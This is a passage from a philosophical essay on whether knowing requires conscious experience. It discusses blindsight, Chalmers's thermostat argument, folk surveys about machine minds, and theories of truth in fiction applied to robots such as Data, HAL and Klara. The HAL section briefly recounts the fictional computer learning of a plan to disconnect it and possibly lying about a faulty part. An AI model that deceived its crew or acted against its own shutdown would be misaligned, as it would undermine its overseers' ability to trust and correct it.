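The phrase "in principle" is also unclear. Searle accepted that someone could have an unconscious desire for water that a blockage in the brain stops from ever becoming conscious. He counted it as a desire because the same brain state makes other people consciously want water. Critics replied by imagining a more self-aware species with brains like ours, whose members consciously follow rules of grammar that we follow unconsciously. By Searle's reasoning, we are only blocked from noticing these rules, so they are mental, and the principle excludes very little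 of what he wanted it to exclude. It would still exclude the thermostat, provided no species has conscious thoughts produced by a similar metal strip.

### Guessing right in the blind field

Blindsight looks like a direct test of whether knowing requires experience, because people with it seem to get information through their eyes without any experience of seeing. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to receive signals from the eyes. The best-studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of his primary visual cortex on one side in a road accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. But when experimenters make him choose between two answers, he can tell which way a spot in his blind field is moving, and in some conditions he is almost never wrong.

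P.S., a woman with a related condition, ignored the left side of whatever she looked at. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed her two drawings of a house, identical except that one had flames coming from its left side. She said they were the same, but when asked which house she would rather live in, she chose the one that wasn't on fire about 80 per cent of the time. This looks like a sensible preference based on a fact she wasn't aware of. But when Edoardo Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi tried similar drawings on other patients, some consistently preferred the burning house.

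In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that GY and patients like him do have visual experiences in the blind field, but that these are so poor and so unlike normal sight that the patients don't acknowledge them. He relies on signal detection theory, which holds that a person makes each judgement by comparing a noisy internal signal with a threshold.

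A patient with the same faint signal can look blind or nearly perfect, depending on the test. Suppose that his readings average 0 when there is no spot and 2 when there is a faint one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he is cautious and says "I see something" only when the reading passes 4, he will say so on about 2 per cent of the trials with a spot. If the spot instead appears in one of two intervals and he must say which, he needs no threshold, because he can pick the interval with the higher reading. The difference between the two readings averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so he will be right about 92 per cent of the time.

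Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution doesn't explain all the results. In one experiment, Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the images on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported being aware of the image in 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Yet he was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, which would be strange if he were only more cautious about that side. His high bets there were also a poorer guide to which answers were correct, so he seems to have known that he was doing well overall but not which answers were right.

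Phillips can answer that GY applies a different threshold on the blind side because what he experiences there doesn't strike him as seeing. Michel and Lau doubt this, since ordinary observers find it hard to keep separate thresholds for different places. They accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, and GY reports far more in his blind field when asked whether he is "aware" of something than when asked whether he "sees" it. But they suggest that he may have learned to notice side effects, such as his own eye movements, from which he could work out that something had appeared but not what it was. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a recent review, leans towards Phillips's view. It notes that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose between four levels of clarity instead of just "seen" and "unseen", but it allows that some cases may be genuine.

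Even if GY's blind-side vision is wholly unconscious, he may not know which way the spot moved. He takes himself to be guessing, so on Sosa's view he has animal knowledge at best. GY can also reason that the spot probably moved up because he guessed "up" and his guesses are usually right, but then he is relying on a conscious thought about his record.

In *The epistemic role of consciousness*, the philosopher Declan Smithies argues that only conscious creatures can have justification for believing anything about the world. *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* sets out part of the argument. When it looks to me as if there is a cup on the table, I can tell by introspection that it looks that way, and on reflection I can see that this is a good reason to believe the cup is there. Unconscious information gives me nothing like this to reflect on, so it doesn't support the belief in the same way.

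This describes a real difference between GY and someone with normal sight, but the difference may not be due to experience. GY also can't report the information, tell a good guess from a bad one, or use the information unprompted. The zombie in the kitchen can do all three. If GY's problem is that he lacks access to the information, the zombie doesn't have that problem, and we have no reason yet to say that the zombie fails to know. Kengo Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, distinguishes actual patients from those philosophers stipulate. A philosopher can stipulate a patient who has full access and no experience, but researchers have not found one, so the argument depends on what we are inclined to say about an imaginary case.

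### A flash of experience in the thermostat

So far the thermostat has seemed a clear case of something without experience. David Chalmers, who helped to defend Otto's notebook, thinks that we can't be sure even of this. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, holds that no account of what a physical system does will explain why it has experience, so there must be basic laws that connect the two. The simplest law he considers is that experience accompanies information wherever it occurs. A thermostat would then have experience, and most people would take that as proof that the law is false. Chalmers asks them to look at what happens as we move from complex creatures to simple ones:

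1. People have experiences, and there is little reason to deny them to dogs or even mice. A mouse can tell fewer things apart than we can, so its experience is probably simpler than ours.
2. The same holds for fish and slugs. If experience stopped somewhere along the way, then either a fairly rich experience would vanish at a single step, or some creatures would perceive a great deal while experiencing almost nothing. Chalmers finds both unlikely.
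3. The simplest experience should therefore go with the simplest kind of perception. His thermostat has three states, one for heating, one for cooling and one for doing nothing, and it acts on the difference between them.
4. Anyone who calls this crazy should be able to name something that experience obviously requires and that a thermostat lacks. Chalmers can't find anything.

Chalmers thinks the usual objections to the idea that a thermostat has experience would also rule out experience in people. You won't find any experience if you take a thermostat apart, and its makers never put any in, but a surgeon doesn't find experience in a brain either, and parents don't add it to their children. Just saying that the thermostat is too simple doesn't help either. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, where he had already raised the question, Chalmers points out that complexity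 matters to life because adaptation and reproduction need it. Someone who thinks that complexity matters to experience should likewise say what it is needed for.

He adds that any cut-off would be arbitrary. It would be odd if adding one part to a system without experience gave it experience. We can accept that there is no fact about which hair makes the difference between being bald and not, but Chalmers doubts that it can be neither true nor false that something has experience.

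Chalmers calls experience in thermostats one reasonable possibility and doesn't claim to prove it. He is much surer that experience is something over and above the physical facts than that it is everywhere. He admits that his view has an awkward consequence, because if all information brings experience with it, then so does the information in a compact-disc player, in a stomach, and in countless overlapping systems within one person's brain. He finds experience in all those brain systems harder to accept than experience in a thermostat, and thinks some further condition may rule it out, though thermostats might still meet that condition.

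*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* answers the challenge to name a missing ingredient by treating consciousness as an adaptation that helps living things deal with the problems of staying alive. Unlike a slug, a thermostat has no such problems. If the room freezes, the pipes may burst and the owner will be miserable, but nothing has gone badly for the thermostat. On this view, the limit of experience isn't arbitrary, because experience stops where the problems it evolved to deal with stop.

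Chalmers can reply that this explains why animals came to have experience without showing that nothing else has it. He also thinks we could in principle explain everything a slug does without mentioning its experience, so it is hard to see how experience could have helped slugs to survive. The disagreement depends on whether experience has any effect. If it does, we can ask whether anything in a thermostat has the same effect, and it's hard to see what that could be. If it doesn't, we can't learn from a thing's behaviour whether it has experience, and Chalmers is right that we can't rule out experience in a thermostat. But we couldn't rule it out in much else either, and being unable to rule it out is a weak reason to believe that a thermostat has it.

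Even if Chalmers is right that a thermostat has an experience whenever the room is cold, it still wouldn't know that the room is cold. He imagines something like a "flash", with no concepts or thought, and says he wouldn't claim a thermostat can think. If the same control were connected to a water tank, the same flash would occur when the water was low. So nothing about the flash would concern temperature, and the thermostat couldn't conclude anything from it. People can also have experience without knowledge. Someone with a fever, for example, may feel freezing in a warm room.

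### What people say about machines

Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge requires experience. What people refuse to ascribe to machines is better evidence of whether they assume it does than what they're willing to ascribe, because people readily describe things as if they had minds. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people described even triangles moving on a screen as chasing each other.

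For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner collected about 2,400 online surveys. Respondents compared pairs of characters, judging, for example, which was more capable of feeling pain. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The answers about 18 mental capacities fell into two groups: "experience", which included hunger, pain, joy and consciousness, and "agency", which included memory, planning, communication and thought. Kismet scored very low on experience but noticeably higher on agency. Knowledge wasn't one of the 18 capacities, but if people think of it as similar to memory and thought, these results suggest that they could ascribe it to a robot without supposing that the robot feels anything.

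The two groups partly reflect the method. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that comparing such different characters shows how people think the characters differ, not how they divide up the mind. They asked people which of 40 capacities a single being had, usually a beetle or a robot. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. The "mind" group contained abilities to pick up and use information, such as detecting sounds and remembering things. People were quite willing to ascribe many of these to the robot, but far less willing to say that it could be hungry or feel guilty. The number of groups is open to dispute, but both studies found that people separate what a machine can detect and remember from what it can feel.

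In *Two conceptions of subjective experience*, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) found that people ascribe some experiences to a robot more readily than others. Their participants read about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and grasping arms. In one story Jimmy obeys an instruction to move a red box, and in another he receives an electric shock and backs away. On a seven-point scale, people without philosophical training tended to agree that Jimmy saw red and to deny that he felt pain. Philosophers were less willing to say that he saw red. Philosophers treat both seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of experience, so Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people don't have the philosophers' concept.

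One objection is that "saw red" is ambiguous. Participants may have meant only that Jimmy detected the colour, much as we say that a smoke alarm smelled the toast. If so, the study is weaker evidence of how people think about experience, but it's still relevant to devices that "know". It would mean that people say a machine "sees" without considering whether it has experiences, and "know" is surely just as easy to use that way.

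Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked about knowledge directly. Their 513 participants read about a person, a group or an AI-controlled robot that knowingly risks causing serious harm. People ascribed knowledge of the risk to all three to a similar extent. The researchers suspected that participants might mean only that the robot "knew" in quotation marks, so they offered this as an option, but people were mostly unwilling to choose it.

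This is the best evidence that some ascriptions of knowledge to machines are more than as-if talk, but it has limits. The story presented the agent as aware of the risk and invited participants to assign blame, which may make people take "knew" more seriously than they would for a thermostat. Participants' rejection of the quotation marks also doesn't show what they thought knowledge consists of. In a companion experiment with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart varied how sophisticated the AI system was. The more it seemed able to do, the more willing people were to say that it knew of the risk. People therefore don't treat all machines alike, and they would probably have been less willing to say that a thermostat knew.

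Since then, people have got used to machines that talk. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people in the United States to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two-thirds gave it more than the minimum, but that figure counts an answer of 2 the same as an answer of 90. More frequent users of ChatGPT tended to give higher ratings. As with Kismet, people were more willing to ascribe intelligence than feeling.

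Two surveys published in 2025 suggest that only a minority of people firmly believe that sentient AI already exists. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported that in 2023 about one in five American adults thought that some existing AI system was sentient. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that such a system already existed. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers, rising to 30 and 25 per cent for 2034. The two surveys are compatible, because a fifth of the public could be convinced even if the median answer is 5 per cent. People were judging systems that are now two or three years old, so opinions may have shifted. Nobody can say with much confidence which answers are right, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness*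 that the experts don't know either.

An experiment by Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming (2025) shows that people's trust in a machine's answers depends little on whether they think it feels anything. In the experiment, 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then made decisions they could revise after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent followed its advice more often, but those who thought it more conscious did not, and those who ascribed more feelings to it followed its advice slightly less. Craig thinks we say that something knows partly to mark it as worth consulting. If so, these participants seem to have judged whether the model was worth consulting without regard to experience.

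### Why "it knows" comes so easily

Few people would say that a microwave *believes* there are 37 seconds left, but "it knows there are 37 seconds left" sounds quite natural. If knowledge were belief with something added, saying that the microwave knows should attribute more to it than saying that it believes.

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that we ascribe knowledge more readily than belief even to each other. Besides their reaction-time experiment, they cite young children, who can correctly say that Sally doesn't know where her marble is before they can correctly say where she believes it is. *Actual Knowledge*, their reply to critics, explains why. I can keep track of what you know by using my own picture of the world and noting which parts of it you are in touch with. But to keep track of what you believe, I need a separate picture of how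 you take the world to be, because you might be wrong.

They cite an experiment in which monkeys watched a woman see a piece of fruit go into one of two containers. A screen then blocked her view. In some trials the fruit moved out of its container and back again, and in others the container moved off the fruit and back. Either way, the fruit ended up where she had last seen it, so her belief about its location was true. But where the monkeys looked, and for how long, suggested that they expected her to reach for the right place only if the fruit had stayed still. They seemed to register that she had lost track of the fruit, but not to work out that she would still be right about where it was.

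Michael Tomasello and Christina Starmans objected that knowing an object differs from knowing that something is so. Apes and infants might keep track of which objects somebody has seen, while knowledge that something is so might be as hard to ascribe as belief. Phillips and colleagues answered that there is a single ability, and that apes apply it only to objects because they can't represent abstract facts. They also pointed to French adults, who judged knowledge faster than belief with *savoir*, a verb that French speakers don't use for knowing an object or a person. But Bricker found no significant difference in speed in his experiment with cartoons, although recordings of brain activity suggested that people had to suppress their own point of view less when they judged knowledge than when they judged belief.

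These experiments concern people and animals, so extending them to devices takes some guesswork, but the account fits well. When I say that the thermostat knows it's cold, I already know the room is cold, and I only need to notice that the thermostat is suitably connected to it. I don't have to imagine how things seem to a thermostat. The account also covers the oven, because we can credit someone with knowing what we don't know ourselves. A child can be sure that her mother knows where the biscuits are hidden without knowing where they are herself. In the same way, a guest who can't see the display can say that the oven knows how long is left.

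If this is right, people should switch from "knows" to "thinks" when a device goes wrong, since they then need a second picture. They do seem to switch, as in McCarthy's electric-blanket instructions, which use "think" for the misplaced control. Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood (2013) give another reason for avoiding "believes". They found that many people ascribe knowledge without belief, and they suggest that believing something, unlike knowing it, seems to require mentally assenting to it, which people don't imagine an oven doing.

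All this would explain why "the oven knows" comes to mind, but it wouldn't show whether it's true. We may find it easy to say because the oven meets the requirements for knowing, or because an ability that evolved for dealing with other minds responds to anything that reliably matches the facts. Bricker's argument from judgements about knowledge to knowledge itself doesn't settle this, because it applies only to judgements that already get the structure of knowledge right, and whether this one does is in dispute.

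### Checking a verdict

One way to check what "knows" adds is to replace it with "registers" and see whether anything is lost. "The thermostat registers that the air at its sensor has fallen to 19 degrees" leaves out nothing that would help predict or repair the thermostat. It's an improvement, because it includes the temperature and where it was measured. "The oven registers that 37 seconds of heating are left" works just as well.

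Replacing "knows" with "registers" loses information about the person in the kitchen. "She registers that it's cold" would be true if she had only shivered in her sleep. It doesn't imply that she can say why she thinks so, that she will expect the butter to be hard, or that she'll change her mind if she finds she has a fever. Similarly, a diabetic's body registers that his blood sugar is high some time before he knows it, and he can't decide to take insulin until he knows. The replacement loses something with the dog too, though less, since the dog can learn when the beep doesn't mean food.

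We have to be able to check for whatever "registers" leaves out. If the only complaint is that the word sounds cold, the difference may lie in how we feel about people and thermostats. If the complaint is that it leaves out experience, we should ask whether we would say the same about the sleeping woman and her address.

The other check is to ask a person and a device for the same evidence. We often accept a person's word after one correct answer because we rightly assume that they could say more if asked. That assumption needs support when the answer comes from a machine, but it can also fail for people, so we need to ask both the kind of follow-up questions that the talking thermometer couldn't answer. If the machine replies well, we also need to find out whether somebody recorded the reply in advance, though a person can also recite what they have learned by heart.

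If we apply this standard fairly, it will sometimes count against a person. Suppose a new kitchen hand calls out the numbers on the oven's display to the chef, but nobody has told him what they measure. He sees every digit clearly and is right every time, but he doesn't know how long the soup has left.

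## Judging whether a robot in a story knows

The chef can find out how much the kitchen hand understands by asking him what the numbers measure, but nobody can question the robot in the cellar. If the author writes that it "knew that it had been switched off for a year", then in the story it knew. The reader also learns from "knew" that the robot had been off for a year, and wouldn't have learned this if the author had written "thought" instead.

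Many narrators don't say outright what a robot knows. Suppose a story reads: "The robot in the cellar moved its arm. It looked for some time at the dust that fell off. Then it went upstairs and asked what year it was." This narrator never says that the robot knows anything or has a mind, but most readers will feel that it knows it has been off for a long time. Why they feel this and whether it is true in the story are separate questions, because readers can feel sure of things that a story leaves open.

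### What the story makes true

It would be silly to deny that Sherlock Holmes has a liver, even if Conan Doyle never mentions it. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) tried to explain why. He thought that storytellers pretend to be telling the truth about things they know. He therefore considered all the ways the world could have been in which somebody tells the Holmes stories and knows them to be true. In the ones that otherwise differ least from our world, Holmes has a liver, because men have livers. His liver is large in some of these and small in others, so the stories don't settle its size.

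Lewis offered two versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) sets out in full. In outline:

- **Analysis 1.** In a fiction, p is true if and only if some world where someone tells the fiction as known fact and p is true differs less from the actual world than does any world where someone tells it as known fact and p is false.
- **Analysis 2.** This makes the same comparison with each world in which the shared beliefs of the author's community are all true, instead of with the actual world. A belief is shared if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on.

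The two analyses give different results for "The Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim by coming down a bell-rope. Many readers think Doyle had Russell's viper in mind, and a real one couldn't climb down the rope, so on Analysis 1 Holmes got the case wrong. On Analysis 2 he was right, because Doyle's public held no belief that ruled out his explanation. But Analysis 2 also implies that God exists in any Victorian novel that leaves the question open.

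Under Analysis 1, whether the robot with the dusty arm knows anything depends on what a real robot that behaved like that would be like. If Searle is right that no machine has beliefs just by running a program, and this robot does nothing more, it knows nothing. If Dennett is right, it very likely knows that time has passed. The answer doesn't depend on whether the story's author had heard of either philosopher, just as what is true in Doyle's story doesn't depend on whether he had studied how vipers climb.

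Under Analysis 2, whether the robot knows anything depends on when the author wrote. If the author's community took it for granted that machines can't know things, the robot knows nothing. If the community disagreed about machines, as ours does, the robot knows things in some of the community's belief worlds but not in others, so neither answer is true in the story. The same three sentences could therefore describe a mindless robot if written in 1920, but leave open whether it has a mind if written today. That is hard to accept if we think of the robot's mind as a fact about the robot, but easier if we think of it as a fact about what the story conveys.

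Philosophers who deny that a program could know anything usually think that no program knows anything in any possible world. If they are right, a story that says outright that a program knows something is impossible, and nobody could tell it as known fact in any world. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested dividing an inconsistent story into consistent parts and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. For example, Doyle gave Dr Watson a single wound, which is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. By this method it is true in the stories that the wound was in his shoulder, and true that it was in his leg, but not true that he had wounds in both. Similarly, it would be true in the robot story that the robot is only running a program, and true that it knows how long it was off, but not true that something that only runs a program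 knows this. The method would therefore exclude the claim that may have been the author's whole point.

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe*, Kendall Walton (1990) compares novels to the props in children's games. If children playing in a wood agree that the tree stumps are bears, a stump behind a bush is a bear in their game even if no child has noticed it. Similarly, Walton thinks that whatever a novel directs readers to imagine is true in it. He describes two rules for getting from what a text states to what it implies, and they closely resemble Lewis's analyses. Newman uses Hamlet to illustrate the rule that relies on reality. If the laws of nature would let us infer that a real man in Hamlet's position had lungs and was mourning his father, we may infer both about Hamlet. We can easily infer physical facts about a fictional robot, such as that it has a power supply, but people dispute inferences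 about its mental states.

Walton doubted that any one rule could cover every story. Friend, in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, agrees, but argues that readers always begin by assuming that whatever is true in reality is true in the story, and give this up only where the work requires it. She also distinguishes several ways a story can guide what readers imagine. To follow the plot, readers must imagine Gulliver travelling to Lilliput. They don't need to think about his internal organs, but should agree that he has them if asked. They may imagine his eyes as blue or brown.

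This helps with the robot more than Lewis's analyses do. The robot looks at the dust and then asks what year it is, and a reader can't understand why it asks without imagining that it has realised it was off for a long time. So the story requires us to imagine that the robot knows this much. The story may leave open whether the robot felt anything as it looked at the dust, just as Gulliver's story leaves open the colour of his eyes.

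Genre can also determine what is true in a story. In Lewis's example, Scrulch the dragon breathes fire even if his own tale never mentions it, because dragons in other tales do. Readers of science fiction have met many talking robots with thoughts and grievances, so an author who puts a talking robot in a cellar can rely on them to assume that it has thoughts and grievances too.

### Why it feels as if the robot knows

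People attribute minds to things much simpler than a talking robot. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 described living things, nearly always people (two chose birds). Nineteen told a connected story.

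A second group of 36 treated the shapes as people, as the researchers had told them to, but they also agreed about what the people were like. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for protection or because the fight frightened it. When 44 other students saw the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

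Like many later works, *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) draws a strong conclusion from this, reporting that observers "almost inevitably" took the shapes for rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. But Heider and Simmel had moved the cardboard shapes through what they themselves described as a fight, a chase and an escape, so the students were largely recovering a story that the experimenters had put there. Readers of a robot story are also recovering what somebody put there, though its author can use words rather than moving shapes.

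Dorrit Cohn (1978), in *Transparent Minds*, classified the ways in which a third-person narrator can present a character's thoughts. Each of her three techniques would do for the cellar:

- In psycho-narration, the narrator describes the thought: "The robot realised that a great deal of time had gone by."
- In quoted monologue, the narrator gives the thought word for word: "A year, it thought. They have left me here for a year."
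- In narrated monologue, also known as free indirect discourse, the narrator keeps to the third person but adopts the character's words and outlook: "So much dust. Had nobody come looking for it?"

The last version contains no verb of thinking, and the reader attributes the question to the robot without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hemingway used this technique in his early journalism, although some theorists have held that only fiction uses it. The technique can make anything seem to have an inner life. "Thirty-seven seconds. Would nobody ever stir the soup?" does this for a microwave, but we learn nothing about microwaves from it.

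Alan Palmer (2004), in *Fictional Minds*, objected that critics had concentrated too much on inner speech. Novels also tell us much about minds by describing what people do. For example, "It hurried to the door" implies that the robot wanted to reach the door and knew where it was. Palmer also thought that readers assume characters keep thinking between appearances, for example that someone who left the room angry in chapter two is still thinking somewhere in chapter three. This habit can lead readers to imagine that a robot left switched off in a cellar for a year was lonely, although it felt nothing during that time.

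Lisa Zunshine (2006), in *Why We Read Fiction*, attributes such inferences to mind-reading, the everyday ability to work out what people think and feel from how they behave. In Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, Peter Walsh trembles when he visits Clarissa after many years. Zunshine asks how we know that he trembles from emotion and not from Parkinson's disease. Woolf needn't tell us, because we look first for a mental cause of what people do. If the robot's arm trembled, a reader would have to decide whether the cause was fear or a worn bearing, and would probably judge by the story's genre.

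Philosophers such as Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto think that this picture makes everyday understanding too intellectual. They argue that we usually see that someone is upset, or know what people do in that kind of situation, often from hearing many stories about it, without inferring a hidden state from behaviour. Readers of *Mrs Dalloway* don't consider Parkinson's disease and then reject it. Zunshine can answer that the inference is too quick to notice, but then it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim that it happens.

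An experiment by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues, which Friend describes, shows how quickly readers anticipate a character's emotions. People read about Tom, who steals from the till in the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe lost his job over the missing money. They read the next sentence faster if it mentioned Tom's guilt than if it mentioned a different emotion, such as pride. In another version, they only had to pronounce a printed word after the story, and were slower if the word named an emotion that didn't fit. So they had prepared for guilt while reading, although nobody had asked them how Tom felt. This is good evidence that such responses are automatic. It doesn't show that readers had worked out what was in Tom's mind, since they might just have learned that guilt goes with getting a friend fired.

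Marco Caracciolo distinguishes two ways readers engage with a character's consciousness. They may attribute an experience to the character, judging that Tom feels guilty, or they may enact it, imagining the theft and its consequences as if from Tom's position. Enacting an experience often makes a character seem most alive. It doesn't seem necessary for attributing one, though, because a follow-up to the Gernsbacher study found the same pattern of reading times in more and less empathetic readers. It also doesn't show whether the character has an experience to share. When I imagine being a microwave shut in a dark kitchen, counting down to zero, I am imagining how I would feel in its place.

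Readers make different assumptions when a story is unrealistic. Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein had people read three stories and judge whether real facts that the stories didn't mention were also true in them. People accepted about three-quarters of the scientific facts for the realistic story and about half for the other two. Someone reading about a talking robot may therefore be more willing to drop the assumption that machines feel nothing. But some departures from reality are hard for readers to follow. Arthur Graesser and colleagues ran a study using Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, where time runs backwards or in a circle. People without literary training did no better than chance at judging what followed from these strange versions of time. If an author wants a robot to experience time in a wholly unfamiliar way, most readers may still give it a human sense of time.

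Stories can also affect how people treat a real device. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a small robotic toy bug with a mallet. People hesitated longer to hit the same toy if the researchers had first given it a name and a short life story.

### Data and the kettle

In "Timescape", a 1993 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the android Data tests the saying that a watched pot never boils. *6.25 Timescape* (2008), a fan's review, includes dialogue in which he tells his colleague Riker that he has boiled the same amount of water 62 times, sometimes watching the kettle and sometimes ignoring it, and that it took "precisely 51.7 seconds" every time. He concludes that he can't perceive time any differently from his internal chronometer.

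Viewers have several reasons to say that Data knows how long the kettle takes:

- He gives an exact figure and can say how he got it.
- He designed the test to answer a question that he had heard people discuss.
- He compares two conditions and sees what the result implies about himself.
- Riker treats him as someone worth advising.

A microwave could produce the same figures. If it timed 62 kettles, which would take about 53 minutes (62 × 51.7 seconds), its log would show 51.7 on every line, whether or not anybody was watching. So we can't tell Data from a microwave by the readings. If the same water always takes the same time to boil, the test shows that attention doesn't disturb Data's timing, but a being whose experience of time never varies would get the same result, and so would one with no experience at all. The microwave, though, does none of what Data does with the figures. If it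 announced that it appeared to be incapable of perceiving time differently, we would suspect a recording until it could tell us what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

Riker replies that people don't have internal chronometers, though some psychologists would disagree, and suggests that Data turn his off. Viewers disagree about what happens next. The review's list of favourite moments includes Data's look at the suddenly boiling kettle after he has turned off the chronometer. According to Memory Alpha, a fan encyclopedia, he is still considering Riker's advice when the water boils. If the clock is off, the kettle surprises him because he has lost track of the time, but if it is still running, he was merely thinking about something else, and we can't tell from the scene how he would manage without it.

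Earlier in the same episode, Data's clock fails to reveal that he has frozen. He and two colleagues freeze for a moment while Troi looks on. According to Memory Alpha's summary, Data's memory shows no gap and his chronometer agrees perfectly with the ship's computer. Presumably the computer froze too, though this isn't in the summary, since otherwise his clock would have fallen behind. Then Troi freezes for about three minutes. This time the others have evidence of the freeze, just as the dust is evidence for the robot in the cellar. Two scans taken 23 minutes apart show that her cells have aged only 20 minutes.

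### HAL from outside

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), we never learn what the ship's computer HAL is thinking. We hear his calm voice and see a red lens. When a television interviewer asks whether HAL has feelings, the astronaut Bowman says that "he acts like he has genuine emotions" and that nobody can truthfully say whether they are real.

Bowman and his crewmate Poole later shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them, and discuss disconnecting him. The film cuts to a silent view of their moving lips. No narrator says that HAL understands, but the audience grasps at once that he does, and that the two men don't know he knows their plan. HAL's next actions would make no sense otherwise. In Friend's terms, anyone who failed to imagine that he knew would be unable to follow the plot. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing plays in which an official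 also ascribes knowledge to HAL, explaining that the purpose of the mission was known on board "only by your HAL 9000 computer".

HAL also claims to have feelings. As Bowman removes his memory, HAL says, "My mind is going. I can feel it." Many viewers find this the most moving scene in the film, but nothing in the plot depends on whether the claim is true, so the film can leave the question open, as Bowman does when he answers the interviewer. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name answers it by describing HAL's inner conflict over hiding the truth from the crew, using what Cohn would call psycho-narration. Whether this settles anything about the film depends on how far we let one work fill in another, as with Scrulch and the other dragons.

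HAL's claim that a part of the antenna will fail within 72 hours may not be knowledge, even in the film. The crew can find nothing wrong with the part, and mission control says that HAL has made an error. If he has, he only believed that the part would fail, but if he was lying, he knew that it was sound.

It would be easy to build a microwave that says HAL's lines, such as "I'm afraid I can't do that" whenever its door sticks, or "My mind is going" when the voltage drops. These would be spoken fault codes. But suppose you silently mouthed to your sister that you were going to sell the microwave, and that evening it repeated your plan to you. No manufacturer could have recorded that sentence in advance. You would have to accept that the microwave had picked up the information and connected it with itself, and you would want to know how. The ability shown in the silent shot of the lips is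 therefore much harder to fake than the speech that impresses an audience most.

### Klara at the window

By contrast, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) gives us only the robot's side. Its narrator, Klara, is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered companion for a child. From a shop window she sees a beggar and his dog lying still all day and thinks they are dead. When she sees them moving the next morning in bright sunshine, she concludes that the Sun has revived them. Later, when the girl she lives with falls dangerously ill, Klara tries to bargain with the Sun to save her.

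On Lewis's account, Klara almost automatically knows things, because a story is normally told as known fact and Klara tells this one. He allowed for exceptions, such as a song whose singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts that he is the best at everything. In the song, Dave is lying. Klara isn't lying, but she is sometimes wrong. We take it that she knows who came into the shop when she describes them, but that she believes something false when she explains the beggar's recovery, and we can see why a machine that runs on sunlight would believe it.

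Her mistakes do more to make her seem like a thinker than her accurate reports do. A camera could have recorded the beggar lying down and getting up, but it takes something like a mind to draw the wrong conclusion from that evidence and then act on it, making some sacrifice to do so. She would pass Brandom's test, and also Bennett's, since she pursues one aim by very different means. She also says of her own feelings, "The more I observe, the more feelings become available to me." Readers tend to believe her, partly because they have spent three hundred pages seeing things from her point of view.

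Klara isn't clearly wrong about the Sun. The girl recovers after sunlight floods her room. If we read the story as realistically as we can, this is a coincidence. A reader who takes the book as a kind of fable may think the Sun answered. On that reading, Klara's belief is true, and we have to ask whether her reasons were good enough for knowledge.

If a microwave displayed the whole text of *Klara and the Sun*, we would conclude that somebody had stored the novel in it. A language model could write a new story in the voice of a solar-powered robot that once stood in a shop window. That would take real ability, but the model never stood in a window, and its story would no more report its own life than Ishiguro's novel reports his. First-person narration is evidence about a narrator only if the narrator has lived the life it describes, which a novelist can simply stipulate.

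### What such a story can show about a machine

In his postscripts, Lewis suggested that fiction can establish that something is possible. He found it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, but if there could, an author might prove it by writing a sufficiently detailed story in which it is true that there is one. *Klara and the Sun* does something like this for the concept of knowledge, by showing that a character can misunderstand how the world works and still know a great deal about the people in it. It also shows that we would call some of her states beliefs because of the way they are mistaken.

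The story can't do as much to support the claim that a machine could know anything. Ishiguro stipulates that Klara is a machine and that she thinks, but Searle and Dennett disagree about whether both can be true. Lewis warned that a story whose claims can't all be true may persuade us that something impossible is possible. He also said that fiction can't replace evidence, though it may prompt us to notice what our evidence already shows. Someone who has read about Klara might look more carefully at a real machine's errors, but anything they learned from those errors would come from the machine.

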